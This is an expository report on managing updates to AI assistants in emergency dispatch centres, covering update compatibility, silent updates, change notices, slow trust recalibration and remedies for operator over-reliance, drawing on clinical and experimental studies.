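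Bansal and colleagues tested how compatible ordinary retraining is by training one model on 200 examples and a second on 5,000, for tasks such as predicting deaths in hospital. The second model always predicted better, but its compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. A vendor's routine update adds proportionally far less new data, so it should usually score higher. Developers can raise the score by penalising errors during training on cases the old version got right. In these experiments, a moderate penalty reduced accuracy only slightly, while very high compatibility reduced it more. A centre can reasonably ask a vendor for each update's compatibility score, broken down by type of call.

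### What an average can hide

The breakdown matters because a better average can hide a loss in one group, as in the earlier example of the gas poisonings. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, simulated updates to a model that ranks emergency-department patients by risk three hours after they arrive. One update retrained the model on the same kinds of data as before. Another added laboratory results, which only some patients had by then.

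The team used each model to list the fifth of patients it ranked most likely to need admission. With laboratory results, the list included 38.4% of all patients the hospital later admitted, compared with 35.9% after ordinary retraining. But it included 4.2% of the admitted patients who had no laboratory results yet, compared with 18.8% after ordinary retraining. In a typical test set, that meant 38 of 889 such patients instead of 167. The pattern was similar at a second hospital (4.9% instead of 22.6%).

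Much of the loss arose because the model had learned that untested patients are usually less ill. This is true on average, and the model's risk estimates for untested patients were closer to the observed rates than before. But a seriously ill untested patient now ranked behind patients with results. Training the model to preserve the old rankings recovered only about half of the loss, so a good compatibility score would not have been enough protection. Separate alert thresholds for patients with and without results worked much better, restoring the share of untested patients on the list to 18.7% while keeping the overall share at 38.1%.

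No one has run this comparison on emergency calls, but the same could happen there. Access to hospital and prescription records helped the Norwegian model. If a vendor added these records to a stroke alert already in use, calls about tourists or patients the caller couldn't identify might drop down the list. Call-takers would need to know this, and they wouldn't learn it from an announcement of "improved stroke detection".

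An update can also change what a number on the screen means. *Beyond overall accuracy*, a review of software that screens chest X-rays for tuberculosis, describes an update that raised the median score from 0.35 to 0.61. Keeping the old threshold reduced specificity from 45.8% to 23.1%, so the software flagged 77% of people without the disease instead of 54%. A corrected threshold brought sensitivity back to 90%, but the new version's specificity was then not significantly better than the old one's. *Is a score enough?* raises the same problem for radiologists, who may not know the software has been updated when a scan that used to score 3 now scores 2. An operator who has learned to act at "70% likely" needs to hear about a change of scale even if the centre has adjusted its thresholds correctly.

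### Changes nobody announces

A centre can only tell its operators about changes it knows of. *Silent Updates* (2026) defines a silent update as a change to a system in use that materially affects its behaviour towards users and is not publicly disclosed. A supplier can change the assistant's behaviour without changing the model or the version number, for example by altering the filter that blocks unsafe answers or the rule for choosing which model handles a request.

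Unnoticed change is a particular risk for an assistant that relies on a language model hosted by another company. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. The balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The provider could switch to a newer version of the model without changing that name.

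The contract should therefore specify a fixed version and require notice of changes to anything around it. The centre can also check for changes by running the same recorded calls through the assistant every night. Some answers will differ even when nothing has changed. An earlier study cited in the same paper found that unchanged models gave different answers to 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated questions. If 3% is normal for a centre's assistant, about six answers in 200 will change on an ordinary night. Fourteen or more would change by chance on fewer than one night in 200, so a count that high would be a good reason to call the vendor.

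### Why experience corrects trust slowly

Evidence on how people revise their opinion of an AI suggests that many operators would adjust slowly, or at least show little sign of adjusting, if they were left to notice changes in the assistant themselves.

*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 participants worked with an AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. In each of 7,200 trials, a participant saw the AI's answer, decided whether to use it and learned whether it was right. The participant then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to be right in future. The rating did not change after 67.3% of trials, and it changed by less than five points after 76.4%. Ratings were more likely to change when the result was more surprising.

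An unchanged rating need not mean an unchanged belief. Biswas and colleagues point out that people may round their answers, leave out small changes or tire of the question. Their formula for an ideal learner shows how easily this could happen. If someone starts with trust p₀, and past experience has the weight of S cases, then after c correct and f wrong suggestions trust should be

p = (S × p₀ + c) / (S + c + f)

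If someone's trust is 90% and carries the weight of 50 past cases, one wrong suggestion should lower it to 45/51, or about 88%. Someone who thinks in round numbers would still answer 90%. But rounding probably doesn't explain every unchanged rating. Participants who never changed their rating in 30 trials were off from the AI's true accuracy by an average of 29.5 points at both the start and the end, while the others reduced their average error from 30.5 points to 21.1.

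The formula also shows why even an ideal learner needs a notice. Suppose an update lowers the assistant's accuracy on one kind of call from 90% to 70%. The number of calls n that it takes for trust to fall to 0.80, still only halfway, is given by

(50 × 0.90 + 0.70n) / (50 + n) = 0.80

45 + 0.70n = 40 + 0.80n

n = 50

The assistant is wrong on about 15 of those 50 calls, when the operator would have expected five. If she handles one such call a week, she needs about a year to adjust, assuming she learns the outcome of every call.

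A notice can shorten this by telling her that her earlier experience no longer applies to these calls. If she then counts that experience as five cases instead of 50, she needs only five new calls to reach 0.80. The notice has to specify the kind of call, because a general warning that "the assistant has changed" could make her discard experience that is still valid and reject good suggestions on calls the update did not affect.

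Some evidence suggests that people start afresh when they know they have a new system. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) examined chat logs from people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, two early ChatGPT models. Their phrasing of requests had settled with the old model, but with the new one it varied about as much as a beginner's. These users had chosen to switch, and the study measured their wording, not whether they learned where a model fails. Still, a silent update would give users no reason to explore again.

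### Comparing the old and new versions

Operators may find it hard to connect a description of an update with real calls. They could instead watch the old and new versions handle the same case. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested which case to show.

The researchers recruited 308 people online and analysed results from 280. Participants trained a software agent that moved around a gridworld, a simple board of squares. The agent gained points for collecting blue and green balls and lost points for red balls, lava and each step it took. In each of five rounds, a participant watched the agent and corrected moves that seemed wrong. The program then chose, from a small set of agents trained in advance, the one that best matched the corrections so far. Participants knew that this "update" could be worse than the agent it replaced.

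Solomon and colleagues presented the updates in four ways. A control group of 69 read only that the agent had changed, and the new version took over automatically. The other participants saw the old and new agents side by side and chose between them. For 62 of these participants, both agents played the board on which the participant had just made corrections. For 76, the agents played a random board. For the remaining 73, they played the board where the two agents' scores differed most, which the team calls a salient contrast.

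The salient contrast was the most useful for judging whether an update helped in general, as measured over 18 different boards. Its advantage was greatest for harmful updates, where people who saw it chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the board they had corrected. The published test statistic is consistent with 56 correct choices out of 77 and 29 out of 69. Those counts give a difference of 31 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 15 to 46. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because the same person could contribute several choices.

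An update can fix the moves that someone complained about and make the agent worse elsewhere, but a replay of the original board shows only the repair. The group that saw this corrected board therefore accepted most of the harmful updates. They were better at judging whether the update had helped on that one board. When it had, they chose correctly 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for the group that saw the salient contrast. They also rated the demonstration higher for showing the effect of their feedback, though overall satisfaction hardly differed between the groups. A centre that chose demonstrations by staff preference could easily pick the less useful kind.

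The effect on later reliance was weaker. After the five rounds, participants could let the agent play for a bonus or play themselves. Those who had seen salient contrasts chose the agent most often, but only the difference from the random-board group was statistically significant. They did end up with better agents, averaging 9.77 points compared with 8.11 in the control group. The control group could not reject any update, so part of that gain came from having a choice at all.

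A gridworld is very different from a control room. The rules fit on one screen, nobody was in danger, and the participants were not experts. They also judged whether to keep a new version, whereas a dispatcher needs to know on which calls to trust it. Most importantly, the researchers could find the most revealing board because they knew the correct score for every board, and a dispatch centre has no such score for future calls.

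The centre has recorded calls with known outcomes, so it can run both versions on them, pick out the calls where the versions disagree, and group these by features an operator would recognise, such as a snoring patient or a caller in another room. Operators can then listen to one call from the group where the new version's results have worsened most and one from the group where they have improved most. Each recording should come with a count of similar calls, because a single dramatic call doesn't show how common the problem is. This is a reasonable extension of the gridworld result, but nobody has tested it with emergency operators.

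### Which changes need a notice

Operators could not absorb a notice about every change, and most changes would not affect their work. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) propose a threshold for disclosure. The supplier compares the updated system with the originally installed version on several qualities, such as accuracy, stability and performance for different patient groups, and combines the differences into one number, Δ. If Δ exceeds a limit ε, the supplier discloses the update.

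They apply this to software that recommends whether to treat a stroke patient locally, transfer the patient or wait. After a change to the hospitals' scanners, the supplier retrains the model. Overall accuracy rises slightly, but the software now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients. The update stays within the limits the supplier set at the original assessment. Under the EU's AI Act, changes that the supplier planned and documented in advance do not count as substantial modifications, so the law would not require a new assessment. A doctor who had learned the old pattern would still need to know about the change.

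The proposal lets each supplier choose the qualities and limits, but a dispatch room would need two changes. A single combined number can hide a large loss in a small group, as the emergency-department study shows, so the test should be whether any recognisable type of call has changed by more than a set amount. The proposal also compares each update with the first installed version, so once the system has moved beyond the limit, every later update triggers another notice, even if it changes almost nothing. Comparing each update with the version that operators last read about would avoid this and still catch small changes that add up.

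Too many notices cause the same problem as too many alerts. If a centre announces 50 updates a year and only five affect how operators should work, nine in ten notices are irrelevant, and staff will reasonably stop reading them. Changes below the notification limit can go into a log that anyone can read.

Releasing fewer updates may help more than writing fewer notices. An operator who needs 50 calls to adjust and handles ten such calls a month needs five months. If the vendor changes the assistant's behaviour on those calls every month, she never catches up, however good the notices are. The centre could combine improvements into two releases a year, with exceptions for urgent repairs, but operators would wait longer for the other improvements. Bansal and colleagues note that experts may not have time to retrain if updates are frequent, and that software often cannot summarise a complicated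 change in a form people can understand. In that case, a more compatible update is a better solution than a longer notice.

### Writing and timing the notice

The first lines of a notice should tell the operator which calls she should now rely on the assistant less for. In the stroke example, Ferrario and Hatherley suggest a banner on the triage screen: "Transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from previous behaviour." Tapping it opens the details. The banner is short and specifies the patients affected, but a doctor in a hurry cannot tell from it whether the software now recommends too many transfers or too few, so the first line should also give the direction of the change.

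The next table gives an invented notice for call-takers about a new version of a cardiac-arrest alert.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Start | Tuesday 07:00, cardiac-arrest alert, version 6 |
| Rely on it less | Snoring patients: no alert in 12 of 40 test arrests (before: 4 of 40) |
| Rely on it more | Caller not beside the patient: no alert in 9 of 40 test arrests (before: 17 of 40) |
| What to do | Ask about breathing on every call, with or without an alert |
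| Reason | Retrained on newer calls to reduce false alerts |
| Listen | One recorded call of each kind, with both versions' responses |
| Contact | The duty supervisor, for questions and reports of odd behaviour |

A call-taker can see from the counts how large the change is and how little evidence supports it. The medical director might also refuse the update because of the figures for snoring patients, and that decision should be made before anyone writes a notice. Supervisors need the results for every type of call, and auditors need the test data and the reasons for approval. Ferrario and Hatherley recommend separate, linked documents for these groups, so that a call-taker doesn't have to search a technical report for the one line that concerns her.

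A new version should start at a shift change, after the incoming operators have read the notice and listened to the recordings. Any call already in progress should finish on the old version. Each operator should get the notice on their first shift after the change, including someone returning from two weeks' leave. Ferrario and Hatherley describe a junior doctor who has not heard about an update made four days earlier. The doctor follows the software's advice on an elderly patient, who then deteriorates. The supplier can show that the system was within its limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when the system arrived, but neither can show that the doctor knew about the change.

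For the first few weeks after a change, a small label such as "changed 3 March" can appear beside suggestions for the affected types of call. It should not require a response or open a window during an incident.

Operators need to know about a dangerous fault before the next shift. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, a study of software used by the US Veterans Health Administration, recommends real-time alerts to users about harmful deviations in performance. In a dispatch room, the supervisor could switch off the faulty function, and the screen could show "Cardiac-arrest alerts off: use the standard questions". The operator could follow that instruction at once and read the explanation later.

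Ferrario and Hatherley also want users or organisations to acknowledge notices, so that there is a record of who received them. The record is useful, but it doesn't prove that anyone understood the notice. After an accident, someone could use it to blame an operator who had only 20 seconds to read the notice before her first call. The centre should therefore schedule paid reading time and record that too. It could also play two or three recorded calls and ask the operator to predict whether the assistant will raise an alert. If many operators predict wrongly, the notice needs rewriting.

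### Showing what the assistant has learned from operators

An assistant that learns from use changes between releases, so notices about new versions miss some changes. In *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019) offer a starting point for handling these smaller changes. They reduced 168 possible recommendations to 18 guidelines, and 49 design practitioners then looked for examples of them in 20 consumer products. Several of the guidelines concern change over time: adapt cautiously, tell users how their actions will affect future behaviour, give them overall control over what the system monitors and does, and notify them when its capabilities change.

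The practitioners found many violations of the guidelines. After looking at tennis balls on a shopping site, one accidentally opened a camera page, and all the recommendations switched to electronics. Another felt that a music service changed slightly every week but could find no explanation. An email product that sorted messages by importance could only be turned on or off. These are minor annoyances in consumer products, and Amershi and colleagues say that high-risk fields may require more specialised guidelines. For a dispatch room, the guidelines are best read as questions that the design has to answer.

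Because crews were scarce that winter, the dispatch room declined second crews for elderly people who had fallen. If the assistant has learned from those refusals, the screen should show that its advice is based on the room's past choices. A useful label would be "Second crew not suggested: this room declined it in 14 of 16 falls, December to February." The dispatcher can then see whose choices the assistant learned from, how many there were and when they were made. If she remembers the shortage, she can see why the advice is out of date. The label has to appear even though the assistant is making no suggestion, because if the suggestion just disappeared, she would have nothing to question.

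Labels like these may not change decisions much, just as the confidence colours in the Swedish ambulance trial made little difference. A label should therefore come with a way to change what the assistant has learned.

First, the operator should be able to open, outside an incident, a list of everything the assistant has learned from her and from the room, with one plain sentence for each item, its date and the number of cases behind it. This is only possible if the software stores learned habits separately from the main model, because nobody can produce a readable list of what retraining has changed among millions of numerical weights. Amershi and colleagues recognise a similar conflict, since a complex model that learns from behaviour can make it hard to tell users what their actions will lead to. If a vendor cannot produce such a list, it is safer to turn off learning from operators.

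Operators should be able to reset a single learned item or all of them. After a reset, the assistant should return to the centre's approved settings, and the screen should show the effect, for example "Second crew will be suggested again for falls over 75." The log should keep the deleted item, because investigators may need to know what the assistant had learned on the day of an incident. If the assistant uses a language model that stores notes about its users, the reset also has to remove any summaries made from those notes, because the assistant can pick up the same habit again from them.

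Refusing a change means stopping it before it affects anyone. An operator could press one key after a call to mark the case "don't learn from this." The assistant could also collect possible changes and present them at the end of the week: "You declined a second crew in 14 of 16 falls. Stop suggesting it?" If nobody answers, the assistant should change nothing, because treating silence as consent would lead it to adopt the most new habits in the weeks when staff are busiest.

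In the gridworld study, participants who saw only the situation they had corrected accepted most of the harmful updates that resulted from their own feedback. Similarly, a dispatcher who reviews 14 refusals that each made sense at the time may approve a rule that would be wrong in the spring. She can approve changes to how the assistant presents information, but a supervisor or the medical director should therefore decide on changes to its advice, after seeing calls where the new habit would have led to a worse response.

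## Reducing over-reliance on suggestions

An operator can know exactly what changed in the latest version of the assistant and still accept a wrong suggestion. A change notice corrects her general understanding of the assistant, but over-reliance happens in individual decisions, when she has a proposal on the screen and someone talking to her.

### Why people accept wrong suggestions

A suggestion that arrives early becomes the starting point for the operator's own judgement, an effect psychologists call anchoring. If the screen shows "fall, head injury" before the call-taker has formed a view of the snoring man, she is likely to start from the fall and look for reasons to move away from it. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2023) treats AI recommendations as anchors and notes that people who are short of time may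 stop adjusting away from them sooner.

Checking a suggestion takes time, and each check seems to achieve less as the assistant improves. Suppose a check takes 15 seconds and always reveals an error. If 5% of suggestions are wrong, the operator spends an average of five minutes on checks for each error she finds. If 1% are wrong, she spends 25 minutes. The remaining errors may be just as harmful, but little in her daily work reminds her of them. People also defer more when advice is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education.

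A run of good advice can quickly make people less vigilant. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Every reader started with the ten correct suggestions, so the experiment cannot show how much of the fall those suggestions caused.

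Operators also lose skill over months. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation: the more a system does, the less practice its operator gets for the moments when it fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply her argument to current AI. A dispatcher who has not chosen an ambulance unaided in a year will take longer to check the assistant's choice, which makes her less likely to check it.

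Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that they distinguish errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which people miss a problem that the aid did not flag. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises two influential reviews. In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey drew together studies from aviation, medicine and the military and attributed the bias to how people allocate attention. In 2012, Goddard and colleagues reviewed clinical decision support and documented how often the bias occurred and what increased or reduced it.

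### Suggestions the operator would have chosen anyway

An assistant that has learned from an operator's choices tends to propose what she was about to do. This agreement feels to her like independent confirmation, although the suggestion is based partly on her own past choices.

This makes agreement a less reliable sign that an answer is right, as the earlier example of a medic and an assistant who each make a serious error in 10% of cases shows. Assume the decision is yes-or-no, so two wrong answers always match. If the errors are independent, both are right in 81% of cases and both wrong in 1%, so one agreed answer in 82 is wrong. If the assistant repeats half of the medic's errors, both are right in 85% of cases and both wrong in 5%, so one agreed answer in 18 is wrong. The medic can't see this change. She sees only that the assistant agrees with her in 90% of cases instead of 82%, and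 may take that as a sign of quality.

A language model can produce the same effect within one conversation. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 US physicians diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4, which gave its opinion either before or after theirs. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had gone first, but only 3% of the time when the AI had. The physician's answers sometimes influenced the model even when it was instructed to disregard them. Having the software finalise its suggestion before it receives the operator's answer is a more reliable safeguard than such an instruction.

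Over-reliance is also harder to detect when the assistant copies an operator's habits. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when a person's first decision already matches the advice, nobody can tell whether the person relied on it. The more closely the assistant matches an operator's habits, the fewer cases remain that could show she still judges for herself.

### Experiments with wrong advice

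The recent experiments on trained professionals come mostly from medicine, and none involved live emergencies. They still show how people with relevant expertise respond when a modern assistant is wrong.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested whether AI training protects physicians from automation bias. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. They worked through six invented cases and could choose whether to consult GPT-4o's suggestions. One group had access to error-free suggestions, the other to suggestions in which the researchers had inserted serious errors. About 70% of the physicians consulted the AI, and the group exposed to errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, despite their training and their freedom to ignore the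 AI.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw an answer from an assistant called CORA with the sources it cited, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could then revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

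In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. The physicians abandoned their correct answer in 17 of these (35%), and the citations seemed to matter a great deal. When physicians judged that no source supported CORA's wrong answer, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one source supported it, they did so in only 8 of 23. These groups are small, and the researchers did not randomize whether the sources seemed supportive, so some physicians may have judged a source more supportive because CORA's answer had already persuaded them.

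In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a sample. They dropped a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. This was more frequent than in the dermatology study, where the 17 abandoned answers come to 2% of all assessments, including those where the AI was right. The pathologists also gained less from good advice. It corrected their judgement only 29 times, so switching to the AI's view made their judgement wrong more often than it corrected it.

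Polished text can have a similar effect even when it contains no explicit suggestion. In a pilot covering 100 hospital admissions at NYU Langone, residents edited a smaller share of AI-written summaries than of physician-written ones, although senior physicians found more errors in the AI drafts (Becker's Hospital Review, *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*). An emergency centre that lets an assistant draft its incident summaries should expect the same, and the next operator may act on a summary without having heard the call.

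Some of these experiments used models that vendors have since replaced with more accurate ones. Fewer errors help directly, but people also spend more time checking for each error they find, so the remaining errors may be harder to catch.

### Deciding before seeing the suggestion

The obvious way to prevent anchoring is to ask for the operator's own decision before showing the AI's suggestion. Swaroop and colleagues measured the drawbacks of this approach under time pressure. Online participants played doctors who chose medicines for sick aliens by applying logical rules. In the second of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, some with countdown timers and some without. The best medicine scored 1 point and a second-best one scored half a point. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. The researchers defined over-reliance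 as giving the AI's answer when it was not the best.

| | Score, no timer | Time | Over-reliance | Score, timer | Time | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 86 s | – | 51% | 44 s | – |
| AI suggestion first | 77% | 76 s | 41% | 74% | 41 s | 59% |
| Own decision first | 79% | 79 s | 36% | 76% | 55 s | 44% |

Time pressure raised over-reliance from 41% to 59% among people who saw the suggestion first. Deciding first brought it down to 44%, at a cost of 14 seconds per puzzle, but the difference in score was not significant. A simple calculation shows why a large fall in over-reliance produced so little. Suppose over-reliance fell by 15 points for second-best and wrong suggestions alike, and every avoided case led to the best answer. The gain would be

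0.15 × (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.045

or 4.5 points at most. In practice, some people who rejected the AI's answer chose another poor one. Meanwhile, they got through fewer patients: at 41 seconds each, someone can treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes, and at 55 seconds about 22. In a dispatch room with a queue, those seven would be callers still waiting.

Deciding first added proportionally less time for physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial. Those who gave their own diagnosis first took 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for those who saw the AI's first. The 57-second difference was not statistically significant, but it grew to 92 seconds and became significant when the team excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions. Physicians who decided first scored 82% and those who saw the AI first scored 85%, which was not a significant difference. Physicians without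 AI scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher than those who decided first. Physicians who decided first still sometimes did worse after seeing the AI's opinion. Their scores on those items fell in 12 cases, about 8%, and rose in 52.

Deciding first added 34% to the time taken in the puzzles and 9% in the medical cases, so the extra seconds measured in either task don't apply directly to a control room. In the swimming-pool example, the operator needs 20 seconds to notice a proposal and 55 to answer it. If deciding first adds 34%, answering takes 74 seconds and she finishes at 94, which is 26 seconds before the gas reaches the ventilation. With two proposals to decide, she would finish long after the gas gets there.

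Call-takers often form a view while they listen, so they could decide before seeing a suggestion with little extra effort. The assistant can hold back its suggested call type until the call-taker has entered her own, then show the suggestion only if it differs. A centre would want an exception for suspected cardiac arrest, so that the alert appears anyway if she has entered nothing within, say, ten seconds of the score crossing the threshold. Nobody has tested this arrangement on live calls.

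Operators can also rely on the assistant too little. Swaroop and colleagues cite research in which people with little time to revise their first answer usually relied on the AI less, and they note that experts who have already worked out an answer may pay less attention to good advice. A rushed call-taker may enter "fall" and dismiss a correct warning because changing the code means starting again. She should therefore be able to change her first answer with a single keystroke.

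### Checks, reasons and pauses

Deciding first is one of several "cognitive forcing functions", measures that require or prompt a person to think at the moment of decision. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several in a 2021 experiment, including one that made people ask for the AI's advice before seeing it, and found that forcing reduced over-reliance. People who enjoy thinking hard benefited most, though others may need the help more. Mitchell and colleagues add that users may like such systems less, which matters if a centre chooses its software by staff preference.

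A stricter form requires the operator to give a reason before accepting a suggestion. Mitchell and colleagues propose prompts such as "what evidence would change your mind?" at high-stakes moments. This suits an engineer planning a shutdown for next week, but on a 911 call, typing ten words at 40 words a minute takes 15 seconds. A call-taker who has to do this forty times a shift will soon start reusing a stock answer.

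Requiring operators to check suggestions doesn't reliably prevent over-reliance either. In Chanda and colleagues' study, dermatology physicians had already made their own decisions and had to judge every citation, yet they still gave up 35% of their correct answers when CORA was wrong. CORA had picked the sources they checked, so a check that brings in new evidence should work better. For example, asking whether the patient's chest is rising takes a few seconds, is already part of the protocol and can prove the assistant wrong.

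A delay before the suggestion appears gives the operator time to form a view without requiring her to record it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports less over-reliance when the software inserted forced pauses according to the user's trust. A fixed delay holds up the decision by at most its own length, and not at all if the operator is still gathering facts. But it does the most harm when the assistant has noticed something before the operator, and those cases are what justify having an assistant. A pause is reasonable before a suggestion to send a second crew, but hard to defend before a warning that a fire engine is driving into gas.

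### Confidence figures and explanations

An operator with limited checking time can use a confidence figure to decide which suggestions to check. Confidence colours barely changed what the Swedish ambulance dispatchers did, but a newer trial is more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, serious errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark, and a numerical rating and a traffic light for each case. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

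The source of the rating may explain the difference between the trials. The colours in the Swedish trial showed the model's own confidence, whereas Qazi and colleagues gave a second opinion by averaging ratings from three language models of different families. Their errors were also easy to detect because the researchers had inserted them. If several models misread a gasping man as breathing normally, the light will be green despite the mistake. Even so, a coloured light is one of the quickest remedies to use under pressure. An operator can take in a colour in about a second, provided that the other models finish before she has to act.

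Explanations reduce over-reliance in some studies but not in others. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also cites work in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. By contrast, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a study of radiology cases, found that physicians were better able to spot and correct a model's mistakes when it set out its reasoning.

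*Trusting the Tool* proposes that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the problem alone, which could reconcile these results. A coloured patch on an X-ray shows a radiologist which area influenced the model's answer, but not whether the answer is right. A chain of reasoning contains steps that the radiologist can compare with the image.

In a call centre, the explanation should therefore point to something the call-taker can verify at once. A 40-word paragraph takes about eight seconds to read at average speed. In about the same time, she can read "Snoring at 0:14", press a key to replay those three seconds of the call, and hear the evidence. The replay would also expose the mistranslation "breathing heavily", which a fluent paragraph based on the transcript would repeat.

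### Several options, and practice without the assistant

Showing several options instead of one should weaken the anchor, but the evidence is thin, and the way the options are presented can cancel the effect. The Swedish dispatchers always had at least two patients to choose from, yet a mark on one of them strongly influenced their choices. A ranked list still works like a single suggestion with alternatives underneath. An unranked list avoids this but leaves the operator to compare the options, which experts in a hurry rarely do. Airline pilots told Zhang, Storath and colleagues (*Resilience Through Appropriation*) that when time is critical they mostly check whether the first available option is feasible. Several options therefore suit an incident commander with ten minutes to plan an evacuation better than a call-taker with one minute.

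Practising without the assistant does not lengthen calls, but a four-hour session each quarter takes 16 hours per operator per year. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such exercises so that people keep the expertise to judge the software's output. They also recommend breaks and rotation between tasks. These organisational measures have an advantage over on-screen ones because they do not depend on the operator being alert at the critical moment.

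The sessions should be separate from ordinary work. Swaroop and colleagues gave participants suggestions on some puzzles but not others. Without a timer, these participants over-relied on the suggestions more than people who always had them, perhaps because scarcity made the advice seem more valuable. The effect did not appear under time pressure. A centre that switches the assistant off for random calls might therefore increase over-reliance.

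Practice should also include time pressure. In the first of the two puzzle experiments, participants who had worked against a timer kept much of their faster style after the timer disappeared. Dispatchers may similarly keep using shortcuts from a busy night during a quiet morning. Time pressure can also make the errors that follow wrong advice more severe. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts gave in to wrong advice equally often with and without time pressure, but their estimates were further from the truth under pressure.

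### Adapting the help to each operator's over-reliance

People differ in how readily they accept wrong advice, and the difference is fairly stable over a session. In both puzzle experiments, people's behaviour in the first half of the session predicted who would over-rely in the second. On hard puzzles under time pressure, deciding before seeing the suggestion raised the score of the more reliant half of participants from 55% to 70%. The others did as well when they saw the suggestion first, and they were faster. This suggests requiring people to decide first only when they benefit from it.

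Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) built such a system in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*. It first gave each participant probe questions, which were puzzles with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Two well-chosen probes were enough to predict with more than 90% accuracy whether someone would be in the more reliant half. For each puzzle, the system then chose whether to show a suggestion first, afterwards or not at all, based on the person's group, the puzzle's difficulty and the AI's uncertainty. It did not show the more reliant group a recommendation when the AI was uncertain, for instance. That group was more accurate under this adaptive policy than under the alternatives tested. The other group did about equally well under every policy, and answers took no longer on average. Electronics For You's *Adaptive AI Support Helps Improve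 Human Decision Making Accuracy* describes a related Harvard system that uses reinforcement learning to adjust how much help each user gets.

This method would need several changes before a dispatch room could use it. A centre cannot show a deliberately wrong suggestion to someone handling a real cardiac arrest, so the probes would have to run in a simulator. But according to the 2025 study, over-reliance probably depends on the task and perhaps on the day, so a result from training may not predict how a dispatcher behaves on a later shift. The two groups were also just the upper and lower halves of the participants, so the method would label ten of twenty dispatchers as over-reliant even if all twenty were careful, and at 90% accuracy it would put about two in the wrong group.

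The system also takes a choice away from the operator, because it uses a hidden measurement to withhold advice that her colleague at the next desk receives. Highly reliant participants reported less sense of choice than the others, but this difference between groups doesn't show that the adaptation was the cause. The operator may also mistake a withheld suggestion for an all-clear.

A centre could keep most of the benefit of automatic adaptation by letting each operator choose whether the assistant holds back its suggestions on non-urgent calls until she has made her own decision. She makes this choice after a simulator session, once she has seen her own result ("you accepted 5 of 8 wrong suggestions"). When the assistant is holding back a suggestion, the screen shows "Suggestion ready", and she can press one key to reveal it. This is likely to reduce over-reliance less than automatic adaptation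 would, because some operators who need the setting will refuse it. However, it avoids adding another change in the assistant's behaviour that the operator has to guess at.

### Supporting the operator's reasoning throughout

In every remedy so far, the assistant delivers a recommendation and the operator has to decide whether to believe it. The eight professional pilots interviewed by Zhang and colleagues disliked that role. They discussed diversions, in which an emergency forces an aircraft to land somewhere other than its destination, and reacted to two mock-ups. One ranked nearby airports by criteria the pilot had set. The other ran throughout the flight and, without ranking airports, flagged facts such as heavy rain expected on arrival or an unreliable helicopter service for a sick passenger.

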